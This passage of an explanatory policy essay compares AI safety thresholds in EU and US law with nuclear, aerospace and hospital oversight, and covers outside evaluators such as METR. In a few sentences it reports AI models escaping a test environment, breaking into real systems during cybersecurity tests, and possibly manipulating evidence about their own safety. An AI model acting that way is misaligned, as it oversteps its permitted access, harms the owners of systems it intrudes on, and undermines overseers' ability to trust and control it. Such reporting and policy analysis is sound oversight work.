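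Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry at this threshold. It says a company should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with full access, including its chief executive, could not use its models to help cause a catastrophe. The company should also allow for AI systems that may have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, since by then they may be doing much of the research behind it.

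Anthropic's two duties to delay both depend on this threshold, so they could now apply. But each also requires evidence about competitors that the company is unlikely to have. The policy also allows Anthropic to pause voluntarily.

In an essay of 12 September, two months before the determination, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR was then in the middle of the assessment in which it would find Anthropic moving about twice as fast as before.

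Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as confirmation that Anthropic will not slow down by itself. In Mowshowitz's summary, the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Amodei's appeal was to the whole industry, so it does not strictly contradict that plan. But on 10 November, investors who had read about the plan in October learned that Anthropic had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

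## Which thresholds does AI law set?

The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws with thresholds for the most capable AI models. Under all four laws, whether a model is covered depends on how much computation was used to train it. When a model exceeds a law's threshold, the company's main duties are to assess risks and disclose what it finds. None specifies a level of ability or risk at which a company must stop.

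### Europe's presumption of risk

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act then classifies the model as having *systemic risk*, meaning that it could do widespread harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. The threshold is in *Article 51*, cited here from the European Commission's text, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

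Under *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, and it may know this before training begins. The Act requires such early notice because companies plan training carefully and reserve computing power in advance, according to *Recital 112*, one of its explanatory notes.

The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the classification stands unless the company persuades the Commission. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Its 2024 guide *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* mentions models that are risky because of their reach or *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A company that wants the Commission to reconsider a designation must wait six months and offer new reasons.

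*Article 55* lists the duties that come with the classification. The company must:

- test the model by current standards, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks

The second duty goes further than any in the state laws because it requires the company to reduce the risk. But the Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

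The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the Commission's preferred first step. If these fail, the Commission can demand information, run its own tests on the model or require safeguards. *Article 93* also lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the nearest the Act comes to a duty to stop. Officials decide case by case whether to make such a request. Under *Article 101*, a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

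### Three states, one definition

California was the first state to act, and its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest law of its kind in the country (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law as enacted; the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

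All three states set one threshold for computation and another for revenue. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the European one. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the states' threshold to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

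Large developers have most of the duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, and none may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

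| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
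| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Further requirement | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | Yearly disclosure statement from 2027 and yearly independent audit from 2028 |

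Illinois is the first state to require such audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The laws define a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The laws cover much smaller disasters than OpenAI's main list. They set no minimum probability for a risk to count as "material".

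The threshold for reporting an incident is high. A company must report stolen or altered model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's model escaped its test environment in July and broke into another company's systems, but the escape alone would probably not have been reportable. A regulator would most want to know about near misses like this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says California will need to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

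### What a violation costs

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, California's maximum fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. A state can fine a company separately for each violation, and a lawsuit by the attorney general could hurt its reputation, but the fines alone are unlikely to change a decision about a major model.

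All three laws require every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but they impose civil penalties for failing to report only on large developers, those above the revenue threshold. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and face no civil penalty for failing to report an incident.

The states can, however, punish a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives legal force to promises that used to depend on goodwill. If the framework says the company will halt development at a certain level of ability, it could be penalized up to $1 million in California for continuing. But the company can change the framework without the state's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore withdraw a promise to halt, as Anthropic did in February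 2026, if it explained why.

New York's legislature came closer to creating a legal duty to stop in June 2025, when it passed a bill barring large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the replacement text has no such ban. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

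The remaining ban applies to large developers without a current disclosure statement. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but includes nothing about the safety of its models. Operating without one can cost $1,000 a day.

### Which laws cover a given model?

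A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* are the numbers the model adjusts as it learns, and *tokens* are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.)

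Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

That is six times the European threshold but only 60% of the states' threshold. At a steady pace, a 90-day training run would pass 10^25 on day 15. But the company can calculate this before it starts, so it should notify the Commission within two weeks of committing to the run. According to the European Commission's guidance, the AI Act applies if the company offers the model in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere.

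The company then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the states' threshold. California and New York count the company as a frontier developer from the start of training if it intends to use that much computation. If its revenue last year was $300 million, it has to publish basic facts and report incidents. If its revenue was $2 billion, it also needs a framework and has to publish its risk assessments.

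### The argument over counting operations

SB 53 summarizes well why legislators like compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a company could know before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three. Tests of a model's abilities are only possible once the model exists, and their results, unlike the number of operations used to train it, can change with the choice of tasks, as METR's time horizon for GPT-5 did.

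The main objection to compute thresholds is that training keeps getting more efficient. Anthropic's policy gives the example of better algorithms making training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Soon after that, an equally capable model would fall below even the European threshold.

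Companies are also using more computation, so more models exceed any fixed threshold. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will no longer be among the world's best models. The threshold can therefore become too strict and too lenient at once, and raising or lowering it makes one of the two problems worse.

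A second objection is that none of the four thresholds counts computation used after training. A company can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together, so the same model may be far more dangerous when one company uses it than when another does.

Modified models are a third difficulty. In *distillation*, a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which can become nearly as capable with much less computation. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make, according to a client alert on JD Supra, but the amended law has no such clause. A company that downloads someone else's frontier model and retrains it with little computation would probably also fall outside the definition in California and New York, because those laws are based on how much computation the company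 itself used. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, though removing a model's safeguards can take far less.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number is only a first filter for deciding who must be examined. The developer of a harmless large model only has to do some testing and write a report, and the examination can look at what the model does.

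This defence works better for the EU than for the states. The Commission can exempt a harmless model above the threshold, designate a dangerous one below it, and change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Officials in the three states have no comparable power over individual models, and California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. If a dangerous model falls below 10^26 operations, the state laws don't apply. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

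The states could reduce this problem by lowering the threshold. Accepting many false alarms makes sense when a false alarm only requires a company to file a report and a miss could leave a dangerous model unexamined. The revenue test already spares small companies most of the work. A much lower threshold would be harder to justify if crossing it meant a pause or an expensive government test.

### Europe's rule that companies set their own tiers

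The AI Act leaves the levels of danger to a *Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission reports that most of the companies concerned have signed. The others must show that they comply with the Act in another adequate way.

Companies that sign the Code must normally define *systemic risk tiers* for each danger. Every signatory must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do. Each set must include at least one tier that the company's model has not yet reached. The company must also allow a safety margin for the limits of its tests and possible changes in the risk.

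The company may then continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model if necessary, and repeat the assessment before going ahead. This is much closer to a duty to stop than the state laws are, because a company can't comply just by disclosing a risk it considers unacceptable.

But each company defines its own tiers and decides which are acceptable. Suppose one company deems the risk unacceptable once a model can save a trained biologist a week of work on a dangerous virus, while another does so only once a model can guide a novice through the whole process. If each had a model that could do the first but not the second, only the first company would have to stop, yet both could claim to be following the Code. The Commission can question a weak tier, and its power to demand safeguards gives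 companies a reason to listen. A minimum tier that applied to every company would be much easier to enforce.

The state laws also let companies choose their thresholds. A company's framework must describe how it defines and assesses them, but the laws set no minimum. Singer and colleagues defend this approach as a way to gather evidence. They argue that acting too early could lock in poor rules, that waiting could leave society exposed, and that companies have much of the expertise needed to design good rules. On this view, the disclosures are valuable mainly because they can inform stricter laws later. That makes sense if legislators use the evidence quickly, but Illinois won't require its first frameworks until 2028.

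### Proposals for legal limits

The federal government had OpenAI and Anthropic restrict some of their models in 2026, although no law set a threshold for doing so. The federal scheme in place that summer was voluntary and had no compute threshold, according to Crowell.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) proposes turning such requests into law. Governments would test the most advanced models before release, and the results would inform decisions about what may go ahead and with which safeguards. The paper also proposes limits on autonomous AI research that would tighten as models become more capable and work more independently. For other dangers, legislators would give governments powers in advance. These would start with demanding information and testing and could extend to restricting a company's access to computing power.

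Having these powers ready would save time in a crisis, but officials would still have to decide when to use them. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX in December 2018 but did not use it then. A law would leave less room for delay if it also specified what evidence requires officials to act, or at least to publish their reasons for not acting.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles. Three concern information: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and *embedded evaluators* (outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's). The other two, pacing the frontier of AI and "speed limits" to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, would limit development itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI builds ever more capable AI with little or no human involvement. Amodei considers a complete stop or pause neither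 feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

A speed limit can be enforced only if speed can be measured. METR could not settle whether Anthropic's pace had doubled by October 2026, so it would have been unclear whether the company had broken a law against doubling its previous pace. Legislators could instead limit something easier to observe, such as how much computing power AI agents may use for research without human approval. This would measure the danger less directly, much as training compute does now, but an inspector could check it.

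Microsoft and Anthropic would both be subject to the rules they propose, and they could afford mandatory testing more easily than a smaller rival could. Still, a legal limit would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which would ease the problem of acting alone that led Anthropic to withdraw its promise to wait. The limit would not reach developers in China, so Amodei also wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

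## Who checks the measurement, and who can waive the action?

Every trigger threshold creates four jobs: taking the measurement, verifying it, ordering the required action, and deciding on exceptions. One organisation can do several, but that becomes risky when the party that stands to lose from the action also controls the measurement or the waiver.

### Who does what

| Job | US nuclear power | A large clinical trial | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
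|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | The plant | Doctors and nurses treating the patients | The company |
| Verify | NRC inspectors | The sponsor's monitors and government inspectors | Outside evaluators the company lets in; in Europe, also the Commission |
| Order the action | The NRC, directly or through the licence | The sponsor, usually on the monitoring committee's advice; a regulator or ethics board can also halt the trial | The company; in Europe, the Commission can demand safeguards |
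| Grant exceptions | The NRC | The sponsor, which can decline the committee's advice | The company |

The NRC's resident inspectors work at the plant every day. Federal rules require the company to give them office space and the same access as its regular employees, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The NRC normally moves resident inspectors to another site within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

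Plants should send in their performance indicators within 21 days of each quarter's end. An NRC regional office, rather than the company that might benefit from a lighter response, then decides which column of the Action Matrix each plant belongs in. Under the 2024 version of the NRC's assessment manual, a regional office that wants to depart from the matrix needs the agreement of both the head of reactor regulation and the agency's most senior official, and the NRC must announce the departure in a letter to the company.

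Hope that a treatment works can bias the measurements in a clinical trial as easily as money can. A doctor who knows that a patient took the new drug may judge a possible heart attack differently, so many trials have specialists classify such events without knowing which treatment the patient received. The sponsor is the weak point because it pays for the trial and also decides whether to follow the data monitoring committee's advice.

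### Twelve more hours for a generator

The NRC's usual waiver for an operating plant is a *notice of enforcement discretion*, a promise not to enforce a licence limit for a short time. In the example of the plant with a broken diesel generator, the 72 hours for repairs end at 8 a.m. on Thursday. By Wednesday evening the mechanics have found the fault and have the right part, but they need until 8 p.m. on Thursday to fit and test it. Without a waiver, the operators must start shutting down a reactor with no other faults while one of its generators is unavailable.

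The company can ask the NRC for another 12 hours. It has to explain the cause, say how it will protect the plant in the meantime (perhaps by postponing all work on the second generator), and show that waiting is no riskier than shutting down. The NRC's guidance also limits how much the wait may add to the probability of core damage, normally to 5 in 10 million:

added probability = increase in yearly core damage frequency × hours / 8,760

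If the broken generator raises the frequency by 2 in 10,000 a year, 12 hours add 2.7 in 10 million, which is acceptable, but a full day would add 5.5 in 10 million, which is too much. The NRC publishes the permission, which expires on a stated date, and can still penalise the company for whatever allowed the generator to fail.

### Davis-Besse's missing inspection

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles through the lid of the reactor vessel. If such a crack goes far enough round, the pressure inside the vessel can shoot the nozzle out and let cooling water escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which meant shutting down their reactors. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring.

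NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year, but never issued it. FirstEnergy offered in late November to shut the reactor down on 16 February, and until then to run it slightly cooler and keep its backup equipment ready, and the NRC accepted.

Soon after the shutdown, workers repairing a nozzle felt it move. Cooling water had leaked through a crack, and the boric acid it carries to help control the chain reaction had eaten a cavity into the steel lid, about 13 cm by 18 cm across and some 17 cm deep. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, less than 1 cm thick, still held back the water. An analysis for the NRC later estimated that the lining could have burst after another 2 to 13 months of operation.

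The plant's performance indicators had all been Green. Its licence allowed it to lose up to one gallon of cooling water a minute from unknown sources, and it was losing about a fifth of that. The licence allowed no leakage through the vessel itself, but the instruments couldn't show where the water was coming from. Other signs had no threshold. Filters that had once lasted a month clogged with rust every couple of days, and photographs from 2000 showed reddish deposits running down the lid. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known about several of these signs but hadn't recognised what they meant.

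The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency independently, reported in December 2002 that the agency had accepted the February date largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. The inspector general also concluded that the NRC had come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although it could close one for lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the charge that staff had put the company's finances ahead of safety.

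Probably little of the damage occurred during the delay. The cavity had been growing for years, so an inspection in December would have found nearly the same hole. But NRC staff had judged the delay acceptable partly because of what FirstEnergy told them about earlier inspections. In 2006 the company admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency, and it agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC had agreed to postpone the new inspection, which was the only way to expose the false account.

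### Six waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. Engineers designed the joints on the assumption that the gas would never damage the rings, but it eroded one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. By early 1983 NASA had classified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and had waived its own requirement that such a part have a reliable backup.

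In April 1985, gas burned through a primary ring in one booster's nozzle joint and damaged the backup ring. That summer, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal finding that a safety problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

The argument for each waiver was that tests suggested a ring could lose more material than any had lost so far and still seal. Every safe return seemed to support this, but several of those flights came back with more damage, and engineers did not fully understand the cause. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

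On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger below 12 °C. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. The next morning a joint in the right-hand booster failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

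The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. She called what happened the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept a fault because earlier decisions to tolerate it turned out well. If she is right, following the waiver procedure more strictly would not have saved the crew, because the procedure let the manager responsible for the boosters lift the constraint on them.

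### When is a waiver defensible?

The strongest reason for a waiver is that the required action would be dangerous. Shutting down a reactor while one of its generators is unavailable carries some risk, so letting it run for 12 more hours may be safer. By contrast, keeping a shuttle on the ground doesn't put a crew at risk in orbit, and a planned shutdown at Davis-Besse would have cost FirstEnergy mostly money.

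Waiving an inspection is also more dangerous than it looks, because the people who grant the waiver can't estimate the risk they are accepting. The mechanics repairing the generator know what is wrong with it and roughly when they will finish, but nobody at the NRC knew the condition of Davis-Besse's lid.

Six waivers in a row amount to a new threshold that nobody has analysed. Giving each waiver an expiry date helps prevent this, and a nuclear plant that permanently needs a longer repair time has to apply to change its licence. Requiring approval from outside the organisation also helps, but at Davis-Besse the outside regulator accepted both the company's account and its concern about cost.

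AI companies' rules for exceptions look weak by comparison. OpenAI has to announce when it relaxes its safeguards in response to a competitor, which is better than NASA's practice, but it grants itself permission to do so. The reason would usually be competition rather than a danger in keeping the safeguards.

A company that can rewrite its own thresholds has little need for a waiver. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a badly worded threshold can make it more useful, but no outsider had to approve these changes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei defended withdrawing the company's promise to stop as necessary for flexibility. NASA had similar flexibility in 1985, when it repeatedly waived a launch constraint imposed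 because of damage to the space shuttle's O-ring seals.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside checking of AI companies has grown quickly from a low base. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, working from redacted and unredacted drafts and asking the company for further evidence. METR conceded that its methods would not work against a company trying to game the review. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot.

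In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", which is close to what the NRC's rules require for resident inspectors. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

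METR had such access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over 11 weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, close to the 1,250 or so that the NRC will now spend each year on baseline inspections of a typical two-reactor site. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

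Access of this kind can reveal weaknesses that the public would not see. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) drew on the company's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

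Even preparing for outside evaluators can reveal problems that a company's own checks missed. Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant set. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

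### Who gets to see the evidence?

The October review took place under older terms that let Anthropic veto the document or redact any part of it, but the company removed nothing. In the November study, Anthropic could redact only information that was not already public, yet it removed most of the key evidence. The most likely explanation is that the November team had seen far more confidential information. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that something important is missing.

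Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, giving the same commercial reasons that Anthropic had given for the redactions. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that a reason for not publishing the evidence did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

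Byrne's distinction is a good one. The NRC also keeps some details of plant security from the public, but it sees them itself and can order a plant to act. METR has seen Anthropic's evidence but can't order the company to act, while the committee, which could press for new laws, hasn't seen it. Anthropic's worry about leaks is reasonable, since every extra copy is another target. METR's *Updates* reported two security incidents at METR in 2026, though METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

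*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

The complaint about staffing looks weaker after the November study, and METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. Social ties are harder to assess, but they did not stop METR from finding in May that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. Gyges's strongest argument is about authority, because Anthropic can decide not to invite METR back after a critical report, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

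### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

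The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed. OpenAI did give outside evaluators some access. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. A METR staff member and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in the system. But if employees believe that a careless conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, whatever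 the real reason for the dismissals.

The law protects nuclear workers who report safety concerns better than it protects AI workers. US nuclear plants may not punish an employee for taking a safety concern to the NRC. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at AI companies who report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not cover reports to an outside nonprofit such as METR.

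### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to get into other systems.
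2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord covers measurement and verification well for a document of one or two pages, but it contains no thresholds and lets the companies decide whether to stop or make exceptions. Requests for waivers could naturally go to the board committee, because its members do not run the projects that would benefit. NASA's senior officials never had the chance to review the waivers for the O-rings.

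Nothing in the accord is legally enforceable. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu also notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the second layer has little effect if executives ignore it.

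### What governments can insist on

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can use the Commission's powers under the AI Act to demand the evidence. METR gives the office technical assistance, so the regulator can now draw on some of the same expertise.

By early December, four months after it could first use those powers, the office did not appear to have fined a developer or asked one to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a new regulator. The office also prefers to start with private talks, so the lack of public action could mean either that companies are complying or that the office has not yet pressed them.

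Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release but relies on companies to submit them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, told Parliament that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing the most capable models before deployment. Both accounts can be true, because voluntary testing can cover most models and still miss one that a company withholds.

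UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records the question Elmore was answering. David Reed, a Conservative MP, had asked whether ministers had discussed with the United States a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. The question is weak evidence of a pause. Elmore's answer did not confirm one, and White's letter the next day mentioned the company's voluntary steps on safety but not a pause. If Anthropic did pause a release, it can end the pause without asking anyone.

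## How do mandatory thresholds change behaviour?

Attaching a penalty to a number usually changes what people do. Some of these changes are intended, such as faster treatment, and others only make the number look better. The best evidence comes from hospitals, which have worked under strict targets for years and keep records on millions of patients.

### Why cases pile up at the limit

Suppose a hospital pays a €200 fine for every emergency patient who stays longer than 240 minutes, and each minute it cuts from a stay costs €5 in extra staff time. Three patients are on course to stay for 200, 245 and 330 minutes.

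Suppose a hospital is fined €200 for each patient who stays longer than 240 minutes, and shortening a stay costs €5 per minute. The hospital gains nothing by hurrying a patient who would leave before the limit anyway. If a patient would otherwise stay 245 minutes, spending €25 avoids the fine. If a patient would otherwise stay 330 minutes, avoiding the fine would cost €450, so the hospital pays the fine and then has no financial reason to hurry at all. The break-even point is 200 / 5 = 40 minutes past the limit. Patients on course to stay between 240 and 280 minutes will therefore leave at about 240, and a chart of all stays will show a spike at the limit and a gap just after it. Economists call this pile-up *bunching*.

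Clerks can produce the same spike by recording longer stays as 239 minutes, just under the four-hour limit. A false entry takes a few seconds whether the patient stayed 245 minutes or 330, so it is worth the effort in both cases. An inspector can't tell from the spike alone whether the hospital treated patients faster or changed its records.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) connects such problems to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart studied the British government's attempt to control inflation through money supply targets. He concluded that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control, because those who produce the data change their behaviour. Waiting times, for example, might stop being a good guide to a hospital's quality once managers can lose their jobs over them.

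People who are comfortably within a limit may also let their performance slip towards it, or hold back so that nobody raises the target. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so factory directors had reason not to exceed it by much. Bevan and Hood quote a saying that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

### England's four-hour target

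In the early 2000s the English health service began publishing ratings of its hospitals, and managers whose hospitals did badly could lose their jobs. One of the main targets was to treat emergency patients and then admit them, transfer them or send them home within four hours. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than that. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using emergency departments.

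Bevan and Hood gathered evidence that some of the improvement was for show. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Some left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients were seen within the limit, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. Although patients may misjudge how long they waited, the gap is large.

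The ambulance service had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some local services managed only 40%, and afterwards even the worst managed nearly 70%. Inspectors then found that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. In some records, the number of recorded responses spiked just before eight minutes and dropped suddenly just after.

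The most serious harm occurred in work that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

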